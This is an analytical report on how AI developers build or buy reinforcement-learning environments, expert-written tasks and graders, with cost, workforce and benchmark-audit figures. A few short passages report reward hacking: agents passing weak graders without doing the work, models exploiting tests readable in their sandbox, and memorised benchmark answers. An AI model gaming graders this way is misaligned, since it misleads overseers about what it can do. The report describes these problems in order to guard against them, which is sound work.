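A team that can produce environments, tasks and rollouts has to decide which to add. He et al., who found that new repositories help much more than new content in old ones, also compared these three. They varied one at a time, using 8 to 256 environments, 320 to 10,240 tasks, or 1 to 32 rollouts per task-environment pair. When they varied environments or tasks, they kept total training almost constant, so the larger collections had no advantage from longer training.

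For an 8-billion-parameter model doing mathematics with a Python tool, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for rollouts. Doubling the number of environments would cut the removable loss by about 25%, doubling the tasks by 16%, and doubling the rollouts by 7%. Extra tasks helped very little when there were few environments.

This ranking held in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and field that He and colleagues tried. The models were Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The fields were mathematics and code, software repair, websites, simulated applications, and search. It is unknown whether the ranking also holds for the far larger models that leading developers train.

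The benefit of adding environments depends partly on how they differ. In the mathematics runs, environments differed only in technical details, such as whether variables persisted between Python calls. With applications, a team can add a new application or a variant of an existing one, and He and colleagues compared the two while keeping the number of environments at 64. They tested the models on applications that had not appeared in training. A model trained on 64 variants of one application succeeded in 28.1% of the test tasks, compared with 36.5% for a model trained on eight variants of each of eight applications.

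Changing only the random starting data, which puts new content in an old environment, added very little. If the same is true of the retail task and others like it, Hu and colleagues would gain more from writing another generator than from rerunning an old one with a new seed.

He and colleagues spent between $2.90 and $11.80 per environment, depending on the field and the computers, including the cost of delays, failed runs and idle machines. Many of these environments were machine-generated variants, so the range can't be used to estimate the cost of a faithful copy of Salesforce. They calculate that a new application or repository is the best use of money as long as it costs less than about $40, and they suspect that a repository with working tests costs more. A good copy of a commercial product costs far more than $40. By this calculation, a developer that already owns a few such copies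 should usually spend additional money on tasks for them, unless it wants the model to master another particular product.

Artificial environments were also an imperfect substitute for real ones. In an equal mixture, an artificial environment from the best generator was worth about 0.71 of a real one. Once artificial environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one, success fell 5% below the level reached with real environments alone. The gains from EnvScaler are consistent with this, because Song and colleagues compared their trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on real systems.

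### The work left for people

Simulated tools are now so easy to make that an inspector can infer almost nothing when a developer doesn't buy them. Faithful copies of commercial products are harder to make, so a lack of orders for those is slightly more informative. But the developer could be training its agents on function calls alone, or its own engineers could be building the copies.

Those engineers would need original products to compare their copies with. Google can use its own office applications. Other developers could subscribe to a product and study it as customers, as far as its terms allow. The comparison is slow because it has to cover the actions the product blocks as well as those it permits. Coding agents can do only part of this work, and a person still has to decide which differences matter.

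The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the difficulty lay more in judgement than in programming. According to one founder, knowledge of the field and skill in prompting matter more than machine-learning expertise for creating tasks. A researcher added that task creators need a sense of how customers use the software. Another founder said that finding experts was not especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was.

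An AI developer has plenty of engineers who know from experience how programmers work, but probably far fewer people who know when a hospital's billing clerk may override a rejected claim. If the environment gets that rule wrong, the grader will probably get it wrong too, and training will teach the model to break the real rule.

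## Replacing outside experts who write and grade tasks

The billing clerk's rule is the kind of knowledge developers buy from firms like Mercor and Handshake. A developer that stopped buying it would need to find other people who know such rules, and a way to turn what they know into tasks with reliable graders.

### One financial model, from request to grader

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Handshake and a group of bankers made 100 investment-banking tasks. In some of them, an AI agent has to build an Excel workbook for a leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money. The workbook must project the company's finances, set out the loans and calculate the investor's return.

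A banker picks a job from their own career and writes the request much as a senior colleague once put it. The banker then does the job with only the files and data tools that the agent will have, adding files if something is missing. The finished workbook is the reference solution. Handshake also runs an AI agent on the request, and the banker compares the agent's workbook with their own to see which mistakes the rubric should cover.

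Writing the rubrics was harder than Handshake expected. Different bankers pointed out very different flaws in the same workbook, and their rubrics for similar tasks didn't match. Handshake eventually gave them criteria drafted by a language model, along with templates in which they filled in key figures such as the company's debt. The final rubrics average 150 criteria. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, from 1 for something nice to have to 10 for something critical, and $p_i$ is 1 if the workbook passes and 0 if it fails:

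$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With so many criteria, one critical failure lowers the score by only a few points. Lau and colleagues warn that work can score above 95 and still be unfit to send to a client.

A second banker reviews the request, the reference solution and the rubric, and the two bankers revise them until both are satisfied. Two more bankers then accept the task or send it back.

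Reading a task is a weaker check than doing it, so some teams also have someone who had no part in writing the task solve it blind. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) did this for 96 of the 480 tasks that Mercor had built in banking, consulting and law. They found a minor problem in 10% of the 96, although every task had already gone through several rounds of review. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks, two people independently completed every task.

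The team also has to measure difficulty against the model it wants to train. In the talk Sequoia Capital published, Foody said the model should fail the ideal task on its first attempt but get it right once or twice in 16. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest become learnable as training proceeds. A blind solution is especially useful for the tasks at 0%, since it shows they are possible. GPT-5.2, one of the two best models Vidgen and colleagues tested, failed all eight attempts at 60% of Mercor's tasks. It could have learned from those attempts only if the rubric gave partial credit.

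Finally, the team looks for ways an agent could score well without doing the work. In one *OSWorld 2.0* example, the task requires the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops along the way, so a driving route could pass. Similarly, an agent working on a buyout workbook could type in a plausible return without calculating it. Handshake's grading model opens the file and can check the formulas as well as the values.

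Training produces far too many rollouts for experts to grade more than a small fraction of them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) found that a professional needed over an hour to grade one comparison between pieces of work. Handshake's grading model matched bankers' verdicts 88.2% of the time, while bankers agreed with one another 84.6% of the time. A developer therefore needs experts mainly before training starts, to decide what good work looks like and to check that the grading model agrees with them.

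### Hours per task

Handshake's 172 bankers worked more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours per finished task, although a banker takes only five hours on average to complete one. The total probably includes time spent on the many drafts that Handshake didn't use.

Other projects needed much less time. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,100 hours of auditors' time for 90 tasks, or about 12 hours each, though the agent completes documents in half of the tasks and reviews the same documents in the other half. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web research, estimates 9 to 18 hours per task. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), annotators spent four hours designing and recording each computer task, and reviewers spent almost two more checking it.

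All of these are tests, and training tasks are probably quicker to make. Mechanize, an environment start-up, explains in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* that a developer may run a trusted test on every new version of a model but use a training task only a couple of times, so it will pay more for each test task and prefer training tasks that are cheap and numerous. Foody gave the example of a task that takes ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, which is close to the auditors' figure and far below the bankers'.

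The hours of expert work per task are likely to grow as models improve, because somebody has to do each task at least once to produce a reference solution. The 21 tasks in *DeepFinance* (2026) take a finance professional 27.1 hours on average, and each has about 84 grading criteria. Foody expects developers to want tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

### Why managing experts is harder than finding them

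Professional knowledge is the most obvious requirement and may be the easiest to hire for. Handshake asked for only two years of investment banking experience, and almost half of its contributors were analysts, the most junior rank. Patwardhan and colleagues set a minimum of four years of experience, and their experts averaged 14.

Someone on the team also has to know what current models get wrong, and this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Mechanize's chief technology officer, Ege Erdil, said that a year earlier, precise instructions were enough to make a useful coding task, such as raising the maximum length of a password from eight characters to 16, which models now do reliably. One of the company's newer tests asks a model to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models check that a game starts but never play it, so they miss bugs that appear later.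 One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of coding agents may be better at finding such limits than an AI researcher. Developers should be well placed to find them because they can watch their own unreleased models fail, while a vendor depends on whatever access its client provides.

Managing quality across many writers seems to be the hardest part. Besides the founder who found experts harder to manage than to recruit, Barber and Denain interviewed another who said the only limit on the company's revenue was maintaining quality while making more tasks. Vendors have a reason to stress this difficulty because they sell quality control, but a researcher at a newer AI developer, a potential customer, agreed. The researcher said good supervisors were hard to find, contractors needed motivation beyond pay, and it was difficult to stop them from having a language model do the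 work.

The number of people involved adds to the problem. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, a single Mercor project can involve more than 5,000 contractors, and Mercor has over 400 full-time employees. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) report that project leads at Mercor recorded finished tasks in spreadsheets and issued bonuses by hand, and that the weekly payment run took more than ten hours of engineers' time.

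A developer with salaried task writers would avoid most of the payment problems but would still have to check their work, though software can do part of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of having Claude Opus 4.7 inspect a task for faults at about 60 cents. For *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent checked each draft for leaked answers and attempted the task, and only drafts it rated acceptable went to two human reviewers. This saves people from reading bad drafts, but experts wrote the agent's instructions and people made the final decision.

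### How much work Mercor's contractors do

In spring 2026, Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. Mercor has said that its experts earn more than $95 an hour on average. Dividing the daily total by the hourly rate gives about 15,800 hours a day, or roughly 2,000 people working eight-hour days.

The first figure was already low when Kannegieter used it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's website listed daily payments of about $2 million and an average rate of $86 an hour. By November the site listed more than $4 million a day and an average contracted rate of $91, so payments had at least doubled while the hourly rate had changed little.

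The conversion into people also needs correcting. Brazeal and Shimozawa report that Mercor paid over $2 million a day and over $14 million a week in May, so the daily figure is an average over all seven days, whereas employees usually work five. At 40 hours a week, Kannegieter's figure is equivalent to about 2,800 full-time workers.

| Basis | Hours a week | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million a day at $95 an hour (Kannegieter, spring 2026) | 110,500 | 2,800 |
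| $2 million a day at $95 an hour (Brazeal and Shimozawa, May 2026) | 147,400 | 3,700 |
| 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 (Foody) | 192,300 | 4,800 |
| $4 million a day at $91 an hour (Mercor, November 2026) | 307,700 | 7,700 |

Mercor's revenue offers a partial check on Foody's figure of 2.5 million hours. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that gross revenue was $614 million for the first half of 2026, based on financial documents. Sacra puts the contractors' share at 60–70%, which works out at $2.0 million to $2.4 million a day. At $95 an hour, Foody's hours would have cost about $2.6 million a day, which is plausible for the later and busier half of that period. The figures are consistent with one another, but they all originate with Mercor.

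The average rate is the weaker input, because it may give every contract equal weight however many hours it covers. Fortune found advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 for civil rights attorneys. If the lower-paid contractors work more hours, the table understates the total hours.

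Measuring this workforce in full-time equivalents can also be misleading. Mercor had more than 30,000 active contractors a week in May, averaging about five hours each. A developer could supply the same hours with 3,700 full-time employees, but it would have far fewer people to draw on for unusual specialities and different opinions about what good work is.

No single developer would have to replace all of this. AI model makers accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, but several of them share its contractors, and some of the work isn't for RL tasks. A large developer probably also buys from Mercor's competitors, though.

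### Other sources of expertise

The closest substitute is to hire the same kinds of people directly. An AI developer would save Mercor's share of the revenue, about a third, but would have to recruit and supervise the experts itself. Handshake's bankers had to pass a test of their knowledge and complete a day of training on rubrics, while other staff handled the software. A developer could divide the work in the same way, so it wouldn't need people who both know a profession and can build environments. Invisible Technologies, another vendor, argues that such people are rare outside technical fields, and it may be right.

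Existing employees can do more of this work than vendors suggest. A small group of trained annotators made about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which span seven professional areas. They learned unfamiliar software from video tutorials, manuals and practice, and took task ideas from online discussions and their own jobs. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive to scale. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks. But a task can be hard for a model without reflecting how a professional would judge the result, and the median task takes a person only about 1.6 hours. This approach therefore suits tasks in booking systems and video-editing software better than tasks such as building a financial model of a buyout.

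Using experts only as reviewers is a compromise. In *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts in eight fields checked tasks and rubrics for what became the final set of 406. They made 3,842 recommendations to change individual criteria, so the drafts evidently needed a lot of correction.

Records of real work can replace some of what an expert would otherwise have to remember or invent. Huang and colleagues took statistics from past audits, such as typical financial ratios, added random noise to protect the audited companies, and used the results to generate imaginary companies with consistent accounts. Auditors then had fewer implausible figures to correct, though Huang and colleagues don't measure how much work this saved. The records also supplied details the auditors did not know. For example, without consulting confidential documents, auditors could not always tell whether a manufacturer's rate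 of wasted material was realistic.

Few companies want to hand over such records. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* quotes Foody explaining that a bank like Goldman Sachs has little reason to help automate its own business, so AI developers hire its former employees. An AI developer has the files of its own lawyers, accountants and recruiters, but those files show how only one company works.

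Data from a product's users shows what people ask for and where a model disappoints them. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, can build training tasks from such data. The annotators for *OSWorld 2.0* had to guess at realistic requests, while a developer with a popular office assistant could see real ones. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* reports that turning a user's coding session into a task takes 18.2 million input tokens and 1.77 "worker hours", apparently the running time of parallel software processes. A legal memo can't be graded with software tests, and a user who accepts a bad memo may not know it is bad. User data can therefore supply requests more easily than rubrics.

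A developer that is behind its competitors can also have a stronger model write the tasks. Foody argues that a leading model can't reliably write a rubric for its own mistakes, because it might get half of the criteria wrong. But he accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. This would reduce the need for experts until the developer's own model caught up with the stronger one.

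A state could also assign people from public hospitals, ministries or national laboratories to write and grade tasks. The experts who wrote tasks for *GDPval* had worked for employers including the US Department of Defense, the Department of Justice and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This shows that people with government experience can do the work, but it is weaker evidence about staff acting on orders, because OpenAI recruited and paid the experts as individuals.

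The state seems able to supply enough expert hours. If 1,000 hospital doctors each gave four hours a week, and a task took 12 hours as it did for the auditors, they could produce about 330 tasks a week. If a task took 57 hours, as it did for the bankers, they could produce about 70. The hospitals would lose the equivalent of 100 full-time doctors. The quality of the tasks is less certain. Paid contractors already need motivating and checking, and doctors who didn't volunteer would have less reason to write careful rubrics. The state would also need people who know the models' weaknesses, and it is more likely to find them at the developer than in a ministry.

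### How many fields a developer needs to cover

Vendors argue that no developer can staff every profession itself. Invisible Technologies accepts that developers can build coding and mathematics environments, and the technical side of computer-use environments, but says they lack the knowledge for finance, law and healthcare. It claims that developers who try to fill this gap by hiring "find the same thing every time", but it names none of them, and its article ends by inviting readers to become customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) adds that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated models. He was announcing a $750 million investment that valued Mercor at $20 billion, so he too has much to gain from the argument.

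Mercor's own data show that vendors haven't publicly covered most professions either. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public tests of agents with 923 occupations. Only 208 of the occupations have even one type of work with at least five test questions. Among healthcare practitioners, only 12 of 89 occupations do. Vendors' private collections may be much broader, but the map is no evidence that buying from them gives anything close to complete coverage.

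The vendors are probably right that a developer would struggle to match the best specialists in hundreds of fields. For a narrow-tool rule, however, the developer would only have to cover enough fields to produce a general agent. Foody's own results suggest a small number of fields could be enough. He said the training run on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks, from a collection covering three professions, also improved the model's results on *GDPval*, which covers 44 occupations. He gave no figures for that improvement. If it holds up, a developer could train a fairly general office agent with experts from a handful of fields, and could choose fields where it already had people.

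A developer's choice of fields would depend on whether it was a state or a company. A state with public hospitals could staff medical tasks more easily than a private company, while a company might find it easier to hire former bankers. The hardest fields to cover without vendors would be those where private firms employ nearly all the experts and keep the records confidential. A developer could leave those fields out and still train a general agent on the rest.

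## What open-source environment suites can supply

A developer that stops buying tasks doesn't have to make every replacement itself. Open-source environment suites are collections of environments and tasks that universities, start-ups and large technology companies publish for anyone to download and train on. No vendor learns of the download, although the website that hosts the suite may log it. If public suites offered the same kinds of tasks as vendors, an inspector would learn very little from purchase records.

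Most public tests of AI agents can also be used as training environments. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells computing power and training software, explained that a test has the same parts as a training environment. A developer that trains on a test can no longer use it to measure progress.

### The main suites in late 2026

Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a website where contributors post environments as software packages. *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (Prime Intellect, 2025) reported more than 400 environments in October 2025. By June 2026, Prime Intellect (2026) counted more than 2,500 from over 400 contributors, and the company's home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, gave the same figure in November. The environments cover fields including programming, browser use, mathematics, science, cybersecurity,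 data analysis and simulated robots.

The number of environments on the Hub is a poor guide to how much new training material it has. One entry can contain thousands of tasks, while another may only repackage a well-known test. Prime Intellect paid bounties from $100 to over $5,000 for contributions, many of them for re-creating existing tests or reproducing papers. When the Hub had just passed 400 environments, reviewers had checked only about 80.

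Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a catalogue from July 2026, brings together 23 public collections with about 365,000 tasks, of which 198,000 are in software engineering, 137,600 in web research and 28,600 on the command line. The software collections include SWE-smith, OpenSWE and SWE-rebench V2. About half of the command-line tasks come from TMax, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI made with the University of Washington. The web-research tasks mostly consist of questions and a way to grade the answers, so a developer has to supply its own search tool.

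Prime Intellect also stores about 135,000 ready-made containers for these tasks, so a developer can skip much of the installation work that Nebius's software failed to complete in most repositories.

Licences are unlikely to be much of an obstacle, though the catalogue keeps each collection's original terms, so a careful developer would have to read them all. Prime Intellect's contributions to an NVIDIA-led group of open-model developers are under Apache 2.0 and CC BY 4.0, which both allow commercial use. A developer prepared to break a narrow-tool rule would probably not be deterred by a software licence.

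Some well-known projects mainly provide a common way to connect models to environments. Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched OpenEnv in October 2025 as a shared format for environments and a place to publish them. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) defines an environment as the tools, credentials and other software an agent needs for a task. By that definition, an environment can be complete without any tasks or graders. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym runs RL across many environments at once. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart*, NVIDIA used it to train one model in 21 environment configurations, with more than 1.2 million rollouts. Software like this saves a developer months of engineering, but someone still has to write the tasks.

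Public suites for browser and desktop use are much smaller. WebArena, one of the best known, has working imitations of a discussion forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and the code-hosting site GitLab. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 desktop tasks. Neither offers much to a developer that wants to train its model to use Salesforce or a hospital's billing system through the graphical interface.

### How many downloaded tasks work

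Prime Intellect tested several of the coding collections before offering them for training. Like Nebius, it ran each task's tests with and without the reference fix. It also retried failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones.

| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks that passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego (real bugs) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
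| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Altogether, 52% of the tasks passed Prime Intellect's checks. SWE-rebench V2 lost the largest share, partly because Prime Intellect dropped whole programming languages whose containers did not work. A developer with time to repair the containers could recover some of these tasks. However, the total of 365,000 still includes all 32,079 SWE-rebench V2 tasks, and other collections had not yet been through the same checks.

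Some collections also left the tests where a model could read them during a rollout. Prime Intellect now hides the tests until scoring, but the grader still runs in the same sandbox as the model. The company has seen its own models exploit such weaknesses in training and plans to move grading to a separate sandbox.

A faulty task costs money even if it was free to download. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task during RL. At that price, a developer has good reason to pay for a reliable task when the free one might be broken.

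### Results from public environments

The clearest evidence of what public environments can do comes from the model INTELLECT-3, because Prime Intellect released every environment it used. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They trained it first by imitation and then with RL on up to 512 processors, using tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software engineering.

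INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. Its LiveCodeBench score was 8% higher than that of Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. The shared base model makes this comparison useful, though it shows the combined effect of imitation and RL. On the AIME, INTELLECT-3 matched Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters.

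A small company using public environments could therefore do at least as well as a large developer had with the same base model. But these tests cover fields where public tasks are most plentiful and answers are easiest to check, so they provide little evidence of whether the same environments could train a model to do office work well.

NVIDIA's models are weaker evidence of what public environments can supply, since NVIDIA may have mixed them with private ones. NVIDIA used NeMo Gym to train Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, tool use and conversation. The model scored 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 bug fixes from public Python projects, according to the model card in Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*. That compares with 34.1% for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano and 70.1% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which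 is only slightly larger than Lightning. The best model of any size had reached 80.9% by February, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

A few experiments separate the effect of RL from the rest of training. In one, Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air on Scale-SWE alone for two days using six servers, and the model's pass rate on a coding evaluation seems to have risen from about 40% to 52%.

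Training on office tasks produced a larger gain. Prime Intellect and NVIDIA used RL to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 2,500 tasks that imitate long company workflows. Its score on the public part of AutomationBench-AA, a test of office automation, rose from 34.0% to 57.7% after about 11 hours on 128 processors. That is an impressive gain for so little compute, but the two companies had to build the tasks themselves, even though Prime Intellect runs the largest hub described here.

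### Tasks that strong models have outgrown

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a public suite of 4,504 tasks with 8,159 simulated tools, across 1,040 invented settings such as a day spa, each with a small database. One model writes a simple task, then makes it harder in four steps, while another model attempts each version to check its difficulty. In the spa example, the first version asks for a massage with any available therapist. The hardest asks for three treatments for a pregnant customer, with a budget and a minimum rating for therapists. In most failed attempts at that version, the model books the "Prenatal Massage", which sounds right but has the wrong pressure setting in the database.

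Prime Intellect set the difficulty using GPT-5 mini, a small model that passed the hardest versions 25% of the time on average. GLM-5.1, a stronger open model, passed them 79% of the time on average, with a median pass rate of 98%. At a pass rate of 98%, all eight rollouts in a group succeed about 85% of the time, and such a group contributes nothing to training. Prime Intellect concluded that GLM-5.1 had little left to learn from the suite, and today's leading models are stronger still.

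Weaker models can learn more from these tasks. RL on them raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score from 30% to about 70%, though Prime Intellect measured this on the training tasks. In a separate experiment, another model of that size was trained to imitate about 4,400 of GLM-5.1's attempts. Its score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on a test of calling functions and from 0.6% to 12.1% on a harder test with real tools. NVIDIA's fully trained version of the same model scored 73.5% and 45.5% on these tests.

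The method used to write the tasks may be more valuable than the tasks themselves. Prime Intellect ran over 1,000 task-writing agents in parallel for several days with hardly any supervision. A developer could do the same, using a stronger model to set the difficulty, and nobody outside the company would see the results.

### Adapting environments to the model

A developer can also change a public environment to suit its model. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software layer that wraps an existing environment without changing its code. The layer can alter the starting state, limit what the model sees or does, or join two environments into one longer task. For the first two kinds of change, an AI agent studies the model's rollouts to find a weakness and writes a change that targets it. For example, if a coding model tends to submit fixes without testing them, the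 layer can refuse any submission until the model has run the tests.

Huang and colleagues compared three ways to use a budget of 300 coding environments: taking originals from SWE-bench Verified, generating others with SWE-smith, and adapting originals to the model's weaknesses. They turned the model's attempts in each set into 15 "skills", or short written instructions, and gave these to the model without using RL or changing its weights. They then measured its success on other SWE-bench Verified tasks.

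| Source of the skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 47.67% |
| 300 generated environments | 50.37% |
| 300 original environments | 52.13% |
| 300 adapted environments | 54.79% |

The adapted environments did best, but they beat the originals by only 2.66 points. A single difference of this size is weak evidence, because results with skills had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.7 points in the paper's main experiment on the same test. Adapted environments also beat the originals by 2.7 to 3.7 points with all four models that Huang and colleagues tried, which strengthens the evidence.

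A separate, small RL experiment compared training an 8-billion-parameter model on adapted environments with training it on the originals. In a simulated household, the model trained on adapted environments succeeded on 87.9% of familiar kinds of task, compared with 81.4% for the originals. On unfamiliar kinds, the rates were 88.8% for adapted environments and 89.6% for the originals. In a simulated shop, they were 67.4% and 66.0%. Adaptation probably extends the useful life of public environments, but these results don't show by how much for a leading model.

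Adapted environments also keep the original graders. Huang and colleagues count this as an advantage because people wrote those graders. But the original graders for SWE-bench Verified have serious problems.

### Faulty graders and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove the faulty tasks from an older test. In 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the best 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

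The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, such as with a function name that wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics program, but the tests also check the fixes for two others. A further 5.1% had other faults.

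OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole test. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since some of the other 362 tasks may have tests that accept bad solutions.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, trying to get them to recall details of each task. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini did so in one case from the task's ID alone. A model that has seen the answer can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an option from the software's release notes that the task description never specified.

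If a model remembers the fix for a bug, its test score on that task is misleading. Training on the task with RL rewards the model for recalling the fix and gives it less practice in finding bugs.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a similar audit, which found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

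Both audits examined tests that people had selected more carefully than most training sets, so larger public collections may well have more faults. Prime Intellect's checks would miss many of these faults because the only solution they try is the reference fix. OpenAI's second audit suggests a partial remedy. Its AI agents found many of the same problems as the engineers, so a developer with strong models could clean up public tasks at much lower cost than before.

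### The shortage of professional work

The three fields in Prime Intellect's catalogue leave out most office work. The likely reason, according to Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), is that research on scaling up environments has concentrated on tasks that a program can check, especially coding, and most professional work can't be checked that way.

The existing tests of office work are small. EnterpriseOps-Gym, in which agents work across several company systems, has 1,150 tasks and 512 tools. Those tasks would last less than a day at the rate of 50,000 a month that Foody mentioned for some leading developers. Prime Intellect names financial services as a promising field for public environments, but it expects companies to add their own confidential data to public templates. A model could not learn from the template alone how a bank decides whether to approve a loan.

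Paper Instruments generated its own tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, with a grader designed for each. RL on these tasks raised the scores of an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, by an average of 4.1 points across six tests of office work. On the company's own test, the trained model came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, two of the strongest commercial models. The company wrote both the training tasks and that test, so the two may be more like each other than like real work.

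The gain was only 4.1 points, so most of the model's ability must have come from GLM-5.3 Flash itself. Open models are therefore another public substitute for purchased environments, because a developer that downloads one benefits from any agent training its maker has done, including training on environments the maker never published.

### Which purchases public suites replace

Public suites can replace many of the basic tasks in a purchased collection, which involve fixing bugs, using the command line, researching questions on the web and calling simple tools. They are most useful to a developer whose model still fails those tasks. That stage can pass quickly. Reflection, for example, found public tasks useful early on but later had to filter them heavily. A leading developer would still need to buy or build faithful copies of business software, professional tasks, and hard tasks with reliable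 graders.

An inspector should therefore interpret a lack of vendor orders differently depending on how advanced the developer is. A rule allowing only narrow tools would forbid even moderately capable general agents, and a developer could probably train one from an open model and public environments without ordering anything. A developer trying to build one of the strongest agents would run out of useful public tasks much sooner, so a lack of orders would suggest either that it wasn't training such an agent or that it had a large operation of its own for making tasks.

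## What American AI developers already build themselves

The leading American developers already make some environments and tasks with their own staff, so a developer that wanted to stop buying them would not have to start from nothing. Job notices are good evidence of what kind of work these teams do, because a company has little reason to advertise for skills it doesn't need, but they don't show how much of it the teams do. Most of the figures for that are estimates that Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis published in January 2026, often qualified with "we believe" or "we think". The anonymous people Barber and Denain interviewed describe the trade as a whole and reveal little about any one company.

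| Developer | What it builds or owns | What it buys | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Environments, graders, a platform for contractors | Copies of websites, expert tasks | Job notices, leaked documents, outside estimates |
| Anthropic | Environments, a platform for vendors | Environments, tasks, feedback on code | Job notices, outside estimates |
| Google | Widely used office applications | Coding and computer-use environments | Outside estimates |
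| Meta | A large stake in Scale AI, recordings of employees' computer use | Little public evidence | Company statements, news reports |
| xAI | Work by tutors it hires directly | Little public evidence | Outside estimates |
| Cursor | Data from programmers who use its product | Little public evidence | Outside estimates, interviews |

### Environment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

One OpenAI team both trains the company's agents and builds environments for them. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* listing advertises a job creating RL environments and helping to steer the company's largest training runs. People in that role worked on GDPval and SWE-bench Verified, so the team has experience with both professional and coding tasks. OpenAI's own audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that in-house work can also be faulty.

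A separate Human Data team collects work from experts. Its engineers build OpenAI's own systems for gathering feedback, labelling data and running evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Research*. Kourabi and Patel identify one such system as Feather, a private platform that handles contractors' work. OpenAI's *Operations Specialist, Human Data* lists "tool actions" among the data, along with text, audio and video, so the team seems to be collecting material for agents as well as chatbots. OpenAI has also recruited experts through its community forum to label data, evaluate models and, for some projects, write new questions.

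Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI is expanding this team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. But OpenAI still uses vendors. In its advertisement for a *Program Manager, Human Data*, it describes a job working with both outside vendors and "AI trainers", who produce and label the data. The manager writes the instructions and assesses the results with OpenAI's own software.

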